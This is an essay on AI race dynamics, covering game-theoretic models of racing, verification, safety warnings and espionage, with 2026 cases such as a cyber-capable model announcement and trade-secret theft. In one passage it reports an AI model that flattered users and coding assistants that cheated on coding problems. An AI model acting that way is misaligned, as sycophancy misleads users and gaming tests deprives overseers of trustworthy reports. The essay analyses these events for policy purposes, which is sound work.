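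Suppose AGI is worth 20 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deployment costs 8, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each side 100. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12. Letting the rival deploy the same system is worth −20, because the disaster would strike both sides. Each side therefore prefers to go first, though both would be better off if neither did. If the disaster cost each side 200 instead, going first would be worth −32 and letting the rival go first −40, so going first would still be better by 8. Tan concludes that a larger shared disaster does nothing to deter either side.

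The argument depends on each side believing that if it holds back, the other will deploy. Reliable monitoring could show that the rival is years from being able to deploy. A player would then lose nothing by waiting and would have no reason to accept an expected loss of 12. But if monitoring showed that the rival was about to deploy, a player that was behind might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore expects verification to calm the early stages of a race but risk a rush to deploy at the end.

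This prediction resembles the finding that public information is more dangerous in a decisive race, but Tan argues for it in words and leaves monitoring out of the equations. The prediction also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example, if the first to deploy had to give the other side a quarter of what AGI was worth, going first and going second would both be worth −16, so neither side would have a reason to hurry. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the gains.

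### Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible

States may also be unsure whether they can build superintelligence at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, or pause to make it safe. The paper examines when pausing would be in each state's own interest.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, whether knowing the rival's position makes the race safer depends on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be. When there is little doubt about feasibility, each will pause if the other does, provided it thinks the harm from losing control would be at least 1.6 times the gain from a safe victory. If that doubt doubles, the threshold falls to 0.8 times. Uncertainty makes a moratorium easier to sustain because a state that breaks it is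 less sure of winning.

However, the equations represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible as luck in who wins, and one of the states always wins. This doubt is the inverse of decisiveness, so the result is close to Emery-Xu and colleagues' earlier finding and is not separate evidence for it. A state that actually doubted superintelligence was possible might see less reason to race, but it would also see less reason to give anything up for a moratorium.

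Roussel and colleagues suspect that doubt about who is ahead would also make a pause more attractive, but they have not modelled this. They base their suspicion on the original race model, where more information usually made the race more dangerous. That relationship can reverse when luck matters more, so they may be wrong about the uncertain races where they expect a pause to work best.

In other recent models, some reasons to race would remain even with better information. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single encounter between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium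 each country sabotages the other. Adding the risks of misuse and loss of control to the model could make the two more willing to cooperate.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the pace of the race in their chapters of the work by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps would accept faster development if it were open enough to end the ambiguity about rivals' progress before AGI arrives, while Brundage thinks the pace itself is the problem. Kreps wants rivals to see signs of progress such as published test results, figures for computing power and information about new models.

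Kreps worries mainly that governments will misread each other and end up in a conflict, while Brundage's list of dangers also includes accidents, terrorism and loss of control. They disagree about how much time is left. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case moving faster could shorten the ambiguous period by many years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, moving faster could shorten that period only a little.

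The race models support Kreps on openness more than on speed. Public information helps when rivals are far apart or when luck plays a large part, and it lets companies check that others are holding back. But a faster race would sooner reach the stage at which a small lead may decide the outcome, when knowing that a rival is close does the most harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger arises when capabilities advance faster than safety research, which is close to Brundage's complaint. Openness is valuable in that model because it allows companies to slow down together.

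Competition may also reduce the openness that Kreps is counting on. She admits that a country that reveals its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival stays silent, and that some governments may prefer secrecy. The editors of Kreps and colleagues therefore see whether competition reduces openness as one of the questions on which the disagreement depends. If a faster race makes developers more secretive, Kreps's plan would speed up the race without creating the shared understanding that was supposed to make it safe.

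Brundage's evidence that companies cut corners is suggestive but doesn't show how much of the problem comes from competition. He cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems. He reasons that companies would have fixed more such faults before release if they had shortened testing only because they had more experience. But companies may have missed these faults or not known how to fix them, which could happen without a race.

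### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In the race models, a developer lowers its safety level because of what it believes about its rival. Brundage found clauses in company safety policies that allow a similar response, letting a company relax its safeguards if others do. These clauses appeared in the spring 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these policies often, so the exact conditions may have changed.

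There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without protection, a careful company that keeps its safeguards may lose customers while doing little to reduce the total risk. Announcing the exception in advance may also be better than breaking an unconditional promise later. But the case depends on the company correctly judging what the rival's model can do and how well the rival has protected it.

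Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous abilities, but they may not see the safeguards around it. A company might monitor its users for signs of misuse without telling competitors how. Safeguards on a model that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe. A company that sees no safeguards at a rival and concludes there are none could loosen its own for no reason.

Even visible changes at a rival can be misread. If a rival tests its models for less time than before, it may have cut corners, or its safety team may have become faster. A company whose own policy lets it save time and money when a rival cuts corners has an incentive to believe that the rival did.

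Such a mistake could spread. Suppose three companies have these clauses, and each has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has loosened its safeguards. If the errors are independent, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one company makes this mistake that year. If it then relaxes its own safeguards, the other two can invoke their clauses without making any mistake, because a rival really has loosened its safeguards. By the time anyone investigated, all three might have weaker safeguards, and the first company's false belief would seem to have been correct.

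## What an AI company gives away by announcing a result or a danger

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model may want to warn the people at risk. Its competitors will also hear the warning and learn that a model with that ability exists. If they conclude that they are falling behind, they may rush, which could do more harm than the warning prevents. The race models in the previous section fix in advance what each side knows about the other, but a company with something to announce can choose how much its rivals learn.

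### The Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven large organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

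Anthropic withheld most of the technical details because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the code to check that the company had them in April.

The company was much more open about the model's general abilities. Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's performance and safety, described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model. Competitors therefore did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone.

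Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. Five days later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for vetted security specialists. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a more capable general model, around 23 April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both companies' models on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

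The dates do not establish that Anthropic's warning caused any of OpenAI's apparent rush to catch up. OpenAI could have reacted to the warning, to an earlier leak or to neither. It had started its access programme for security specialists in February, and it was already finishing the new product two days after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos was also no longer a secret by then. On 26 March Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement publicly accessible. The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

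GPT-5.5 might have been just as good at hacking if Anthropic had said nothing. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute increasingly sees such skills as a by-product of general improvements in AI. OpenAI may have brought the model's release forward by days or weeks, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

The episode better illustrates how hard it is to judge a lead. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI did so in little more than two weeks.

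### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In another case, a company said that news of others' progress helped prompt its own effort. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI recalls hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions with a $1 million reward each. OpenAI had begun training a much stronger internal model four days earlier. Encouraged by the rumour and the model's early results, it set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems.

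OpenAI's AI agents first solved a simpler problem about fluids. The company then moved agents from the other problems to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents working together found a proof that they can, 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

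The rumour, which was wrong, came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, but not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes until it contacted them with its own finished proof. It had overestimated their progress, but this was not a miscalculation because it would hardly regret the effort.

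Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI had heard more than a rumour. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the pair's method applied a smooth outside force to the fluid, which very few other mathematicians were trying, and that OpenAI's proof also uses such a force. Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before the pair published it, but admits that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

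OpenAI also says it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, including those that allow an outside force. If so, it could have found a solution with an outside force without help. Outsiders cannot check this without the company's internal records.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI started after hearing the rumour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising ideas, because a rumour alone can prompt an enormous AI effort to solve a problem. But testing a new model on mathematics is a much smaller step than rushing out a dangerous one, and OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards.

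### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a formal model of a laboratory's decision whether to issue a warning. The laboratory knows whether its research is advanced and whether its tests have found proof of a danger, but its rival knows neither. Such proof is more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, 20 per cent of projects find proof, and 70 per cent of these are advanced, compared with 10 per cent of projects that find none.

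A laboratory with proof of a danger can publish it or stay silent. If it publishes, defenders repair the weakness, and the rival decides whether to speed up. The rival learns that the danger is real but has to guess how advanced the laboratory is.

After a warning, the rival loses 6 by accelerating, which includes the added risk of an accident. It gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced, because there is then a valuable lead to close, and nothing otherwise. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60 per cent. Before any news, the rival puts that chance at 22 per cent, so it keeps to its planned pace.

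If every laboratory with proof published it, 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always accelerate. But an advanced laboratory loses 3 points if the rival accelerates, while a less advanced one loses only 1. Suppose a warning is worth 4 points to either, and preparing it subtracts 0 to 12 points, depending on how much work it takes to confirm the finding and remove details that attackers could use.

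In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings. If it never accelerated, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often, and it would do better to accelerate. If it always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that they would send only 44 per cent of warnings, and it would do better not to accelerate. At the equilibrium rate, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1.8 by warning, so it warns only if preparation costs less than 2.2, while a less advanced one accepts costs of up to 3.4. As a result, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with proof publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones.

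A government that judged the danger from public warnings would therefore miss more of it at the most advanced laboratories.

### Paying for more warnings

A government might reward laboratories for publishing warnings, for example with money or protection from penalties. Suppose the reward raises the value of a warning from 2 to 4. At 2, the rival accelerates after 30 per cent of warnings, and 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories. If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, the reward would raise the advanced laboratories' share of warnings to 66 per cent, because some of them had been deterred from publishing and their warnings would increase by a larger proportion than those from other laboratories.

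The rival would then gain by accelerating more often. As it did, some advanced laboratories would stop issuing warnings again, until advanced laboratories' share of the warnings was back to 60 per cent. There would then be twice as many warnings, and the rival would accelerate after 61 per cent of them, so the total number of accelerations would have quadrupled.

The next table applies Ding's formulas to 100,000 projects, which would have 3,600 accidents if nobody could send a warning. Each laboratory also values a warning at 0.75, because the laboratory itself would suffer in an accident.

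| Outside reward | Total value of a warning | Warnings | Warnings from advanced laboratories | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 795 | 60% | 11% | 20 fewer |
| 1.25 | 2 | 2,121 | 60% | 30% | 38 fewer |
| 3.25 | 4 | 4,242 | 60% | 61% | 24 fewer |
| 5.25 | 6 | 6,364 | 60% | 91% | 40 more |

An official who looked only at the warnings might think the reward was working well even in the last row, because there would be more warnings, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories. The share stays at exactly 60 per cent because the example has a single rival with known costs. If rivals' costs of accelerating varied, the share would rise with the reward, but by less than if they did not change their behaviour.

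### When a warning makes accidents less likely

In the example, the defenders' repairs lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and the rival raises it by 4 if it accelerates. A warning therefore reduces the risk on average if the rival is less than 75 per cent likely to accelerate.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when there is no outside reward for giving them. Without one, the laboratory benefits only from a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Since preparing the warning takes resources and may shrink its lead, the laboratory will publish only if it expects the repairs to prevent more accidents than the rival's haste would cause.

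A laboratory rewarded for publishing a warning may do so even when the warning does more harm than good. A small reward can still help, because laboratories ignore the damage an accident would do to everyone else and so warn too rarely. In the example, a reward of about 1.7 reduces accidents the most, while a reward above 4.2 makes them more common than if nobody could warn. If laboratories already stand to lose enough from an accident, the best reward is zero.

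A company can also benefit from publicity. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made this accusation on a podcast. If Anthropic did expect the Mythos warning to win it customers, Ding's proof does not apply to that warning. The warning could still have reduced the risk, since the partners could start repairing thousands of flaws. The proof also fails if a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

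Laboratories may not warn if the reward is too small. With a reward of only 0.75, even a less advanced laboratory would lose by warning if the rival was certain to accelerate. All laboratories might then stay silent, expecting the rival to treat any warning as a sign of an advanced project. Ding considers this silence unstable, because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from breaking it and the rival should realise that an unexpected warning probably came from one of them. A worried rival might not reason this carefully and could still misread the warning.

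### When an announcement discourages the rival

Companies sometimes announce progress to get competitors to give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists this among the motives economists have studied, along with showing commitment to a race and publishing an idea so that nobody else can patent it.

Ding contrasts the warning model with two others from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč examine when a company in a patent race can make its rival stop research by revealing its own progress. In Shao, Wu and Zhang's model, announcing a milestone encourages a rival by showing that the goal is achievable, but also discourages it by showing that the announcer has a wider lead. Companies announce a milestone when the discouragement is stronger.

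The outcome depends on whether the rival thinks it can still catch up. In Ding's example, accelerating after a warning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 if 70 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, whose lead the rival could overcome. Suppose instead that the rival cannot catch an advanced laboratory and gains nothing by trying, but gains 10 by accelerating against a less advanced one. Accelerating is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 6 = −3, so the rival will not accelerate. Advanced laboratories would then want to publish, because news of their progress would protect their lead.

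So far, AI companies have seemed able to catch up with a leading rival, as when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on hacking tests. An announcement is therefore more likely to spur a competitor than to discourage it. The announcer may misjudge this effect, because it depends on the competitor's hidden progress. A company that believes it is a year ahead could announce a result to discourage a rival that is really a few weeks behind, and spur it on instead.

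Some competitors will continue even when they think they have lost. OpenAI finished its Navier–Stokes proof while believing that others had a solution, perhaps because coming second would still show what its model could do. A government that thought it could not catch up might turn to sabotage instead of giving up, which would be worse than a faster race.

### Reporting in confidence

A laboratory could avoid alerting its rival by reporting a danger privately to a government or a shared safety body. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues proposed institutions for this purpose. Companies already do some of this informally. Anthropic briefed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Commerce Department on Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff.

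Ding finds that a confidential channel can help a great deal even if it reaches fewer defenders. Suppose a confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, compared with 3 for a public warning, and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4. An advanced laboratory prefers the confidential report once the expected loss from a public warning exceeds that from a confidential report by more than 0.25, which happens when the chance that the rival accelerates passes about 8 per cent. The rival cannot accelerate more often than that, because all the advanced laboratories would then report in confidence. Public warnings would come only from laboratories without a lead, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate in response.

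The chance of acceleration after a public warning therefore falls from 61 to 8 per cent. More laboratories of both kinds give warnings, and about a third of the advanced ones that do so use the confidential channel. Accidents fall by 159 per 100,000 projects compared with having no warnings, whereas they fall by 24 when public warnings are the only option.

These figures assume that confidential reports never leak. Only advanced laboratories report in confidence in this example, so a leaked report would be stronger evidence of progress than a public warning. If one in five reports leaked and the rival always accelerated when it learned of one, advanced laboratories would expect to lose another 0.6 by reporting in confidence, and the chance of acceleration after a public warning would settle at 28 per cent instead of 8.

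Leaks are a realistic worry. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that another news outlet published the plan after Altman described it in a memo to employees. The government may not have been the source, but the case shows how many people can know about such an arrangement. Anthropic had also revealed Mythos by mistake before officially announcing it.

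A warning may also have to reach competitors because they are among the defenders. Google, one of Anthropic's eleven partners, develops some of the strongest rival models, but it also makes the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, so leaving it out would have left much software less protected. Sharing a warning with only a few recipients does little for people who use the same software in other countries, and a government that receives a report might keep the flaw for its own spying instead of having it fixed.

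Voluntary reports, even confidential ones, leave out whatever companies prefer to hide. Ding suggests requiring companies to give an overseer confidential records of their safety tests, which would show how many dangers they had found but not announced. The rule could backfire if companies responded by running fewer tests.

Confidential oversight does not remove the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a White House accord that commits laboratories to safety controls and audits but lets each decide how much of its compute to use for advancing its AI systems. Under the paper's assumptions, the risk from racing is 75 per cent. It would fall to 54 per cent if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, and would be about 4 per cent if the laboratories coordinated their pace.

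## What espionage reveals and what it takes

Companies and governments can spy on a rival instead of waiting for it to announce its results. A spy's report on how far the rival has got can correct a mistaken estimate, and stealing the rival's methods or model weights also narrows the gap between the two sides.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much the difference can matter. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.0, its rival has 0.1, and the enmity is 0.9.

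| What spies achieve | Rival's capability | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each side knows only its own capability | 0.1 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Each side learns the other's capability | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| The rival also steals methods, and the leader knows | 0.6 | 0.44 | 56% |
| The rival steals methods, and the leader does not notice | 0.6 | 1 | 40% |

In the last row, the leader still thinks it is far ahead and chooses full safety. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, which exposes the world to a 40 per cent risk.

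A leader that spies on a weaker rival mostly learns how capable the rival is, since the rival has few methods worth copying. A follower that spies on the leader can learn both the leader's capabilities and its methods. It would learn the most by stealing the leader's model, which it could test for as long as it liked, but it could then also use the model.

### Looking without taking

The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. By 1972 the two superpowers had agreed, in treaties limiting their missiles, not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. Satellites did not enter anyone's airspace, and each side wanted to keep using its own satellites. A satellite photograph could also show how many missiles a country had without showing how to build one.

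Satellites can photograph a data centre, but evidence of an unreleased model's capabilities has to come from inside the project, where its methods are also kept. AI Frontiers warns that monitoring a rival's progress differs only slightly from stealing the secrets needed to win the race. A spy could report only a laboratory's internal test scores, which would reveal little about its methods. But if the laboratory discovered the spy, it could not be sure that only the scores had leaked.

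### The Soviet atomic spies

The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that early reports of the Manhattan Project led the Soviet Union to make stealing its secrets a priority.

Soviet leaders were slow to trust the intelligence they received about the atomic bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a British report that reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. It concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready within a few years. The Soviet government did not act on it at the time. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that such good information might be a trap.

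Later spies supplied far more detail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, described the design of the plutonium bomb. He also reported a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have found themselves, because they had no samples to test. Ted Hall, a young American physicist, supplied the design independently, which made it less likely that Fuchs's information was a trick. Soviet scientists essentially copied the design for their first bomb.

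Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, reports that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. It tested one in August 1949, so espionage saved about two to three years, though this is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation. The stolen data may have saved less time than that because Soviet scientists rechecked it so laboriously, but it spared them much doubt about whether the design would work.

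Spies could not supply the uranium that the Soviet atomic project needed. In Holloway's account, Soviet investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

Spies' reports had little effect on how hard the Soviet Union tried to build a bomb. In May 1945, after more than three years of these reports, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Agents told Moscow that the Americans would test a five-kiloton bomb on 10 July. The test took place on 16 July and was about four times as powerful. Holloway believes that Hiroshima still came as a shock to Stalin, who made the bomb his government's highest priority two weeks later. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

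Accurate information did not make Stalin more willing to compromise either. Carnegie Quarterly reports that Soviet leaders knew from Fuchs that the United States had only a handful of bombs after the war. It had nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, too few to seriously threaten such a large country. Stalin took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe. He might have been more cautious if he had overestimated the American stockpile, though he was also determined not to look intimidated.

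The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests that some of the spies may have wanted a quick balance of power so that the West would not be tempted into a preventive war. The West turned out to have little interest in one.

### How theft distorted American estimates

A government that does not know its secrets have been stolen will tend to underestimate the rival that stole them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows this error in the CIA's forecasts. In October 1946, CIA analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, near the late end of their earlier range, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

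The analysts based their timeline on the American project, so they made no allowance for what the Soviet Union had gained from espionage, captured German scientists and information published after the war. Soviet scientists also had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

Espionage explains only part of the CIA's mistake. Holloway estimates that it saved the Soviet Union two to three years. If the CIA had subtracted that from its forecast of mid-1953, it would have expected a bomb between mid-1950 and mid-1951, still one to two years after the actual first test.

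The analysts also had good secret evidence that they did not trust. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to produce uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The whole United States made three to five tons of such calcium a year. The analysts preferred estimates of Soviet uranium reserves based on pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union had far too little ore. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have been uncomfortable with reports from spies.

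Secrecy at home made American forecasts of the Soviet bomb worse. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* finds that Americans with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer wait. General Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. That control was a real obstacle for the Soviet Union, but knowing about it encouraged Groves to expect a wait of up to 20 years. He also knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying, yet seems to have left it out of his estimates.

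The United States had no agents of its own inside the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute in. The Soviet authorities arrested and shot almost all of them, and the Americans did not trust the few who sent back information, because they might have become double agents.

Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite tight security. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) describes a December 1945 army review that called the project more heavily guarded than any other secret war work. The review also shows how little the government realised that its Soviet ally was trying to steal the project's secrets. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that the engineer Oscar Seborer, who spied at Los Alamos, stayed hidden for 70 years. An AI company therefore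 cannot rule out spies just because it has found none.

### Theft and copying in the AI industry

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is that by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer (not the Ding who modelled safety warnings). According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

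The police arrested Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. The judge upheld the theft charges but acquitted Ding of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government.

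On 19 October, the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus. Ding is appealing against what remains of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The acquittal on the espionage charges matters when estimating China's intentions. Ding mentioned China's national AI policy to investors and applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, but an ambitious founder might do both without being ordered to. An American official who treated every such theft as a state operation would overestimate how hard the Chinese government was racing.

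Companies may also keep thefts secret. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

A company can copy some of a rival's abilities without breaking into its systems, by training a model on the answers of the rival's model. This is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with its models. DeepSeek later said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though the web pages used to train its underlying model contained some AI-generated text.

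In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot check these figures without Anthropic's customer records. The accusations also help to justify tighter limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supports.

If the accusations are right, released models are a less reliable guide to a follower's position. A company that trained its model on answers from the leader's model might match what the leader had four months ago without being able to get any further alone. Its test scores would accurately measure its model's abilities, but anyone who took them as evidence that the company was about to overtake the leader would overestimate it.

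The victim of copying can also learn about the copier. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic learned something about a competitor's unfinished work.

### How well laboratories could resist a state

In 2024, RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo described five levels of security for model weights. They judged that nobody could yet achieve the highest level, which would withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic adopted stricter security for its strongest models in May 2025, but the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Both sources may be out of date, but neither gives reason to think that security at the time would have kept out a determined government.

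AI Frontiers called security at even the biggest American laboratories "shockingly lax" in 2025, though it noted signs of improvement. It expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate because China's government faces fewer limits on monitoring its own citizens. American analysts can examine the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but these do not show what the companies are holding back. China may therefore have a clearer view of unreleased American models than the United States has of Chinese ones.

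Governments have been fairly open about wanting this kind of information. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told its agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. A few months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal China's progress. Neither government says much in public about what its spies have found.

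### Would stopping spies make a race safer?

The case for stopping espionage rests on the same race model. When a small lead decides the winner, the risk of disaster rises as the gap narrows and as enmity grows. Theft narrows the gap, and discovering it can increase enmity. On this argument, someone who wants to avoid a disaster should help protect the leader's secrets, even if they don't care who wins.

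A case of atomic espionage offers some support for the point about hostility. Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, four months before talks on international control of atomic energy opened at the United Nations. The scandal may have made an agreement less likely, though Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case.

But a lead makes a developer more careful only if it knows it has one. Without spies or other information, a cautious leader might assume that its rival was at least level and cut safety to the minimum. In the example at the start of the section, complete secrecy leads to a 47 per cent risk. If spying lets each side see the other's position but also raises the rival's capability to 0.3, the risk is 22 per cent. Spying is safer than complete secrecy until theft raises the rival's capability above about 0.53. Where luck plays a larger part, a narrow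 gap is less dangerous and the case for preventing theft is even weaker.

Protecting a laboratory from spies also hides its progress from everyone else. The laboratory may publish fewer papers, divide the work so that few employees see all of it, and restrict what staff can say when they leave. Outsiders then lose many of the clues they use to judge its progress, and may mistake the silence for a sign of a breakthrough. Even the laboratory's own government could end up with a worse estimate, as American forecasters did in the 1940s, when each knew different parts of the truth.

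Security measures can give a rival knowledge. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist whom officials suspected of disloyalty but never proved to be a spy. He later led China's missile programme. Experienced researchers have judgement about which ideas are worth trying, which is hard to steal from files.

A laboratory could avoid part of this problem by guarding its weights and methods closely while being more open about its results. If its rivals believed the results, they would know roughly where they stood without getting much help in catching up.

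### Planted information and misread intrusions

Stolen documents can seem more trustworthy than public claims because their owner did not mean to share them. An owner who knows about the leak can exploit that trust. Suppose a government thinks a rival is as likely to be strong as weak, and a spy brings back poor test results. If weak rivals get such results 90 per cent of the time and strong rivals 10 per cent, the government should lower its estimate of the chance that the rival is strong from 50 to 10 per cent. But if half of all strong rivals would have found the spy and planted poor results, the estimate should fall only to 38 per cent.

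In the early 1980s, the CIA learned which Western technologies Soviet agents were trying to steal and arranged for them to get faulty versions. Gus Weiss, an American official who helped plan the operation, later wrote that flawed chips and defective factory plans reached Soviet industry. The risk of planted faults makes all stolen material less useful, because the government that receives it has to check everything. That risk can also lead a government to reject true reports, as Beria did.

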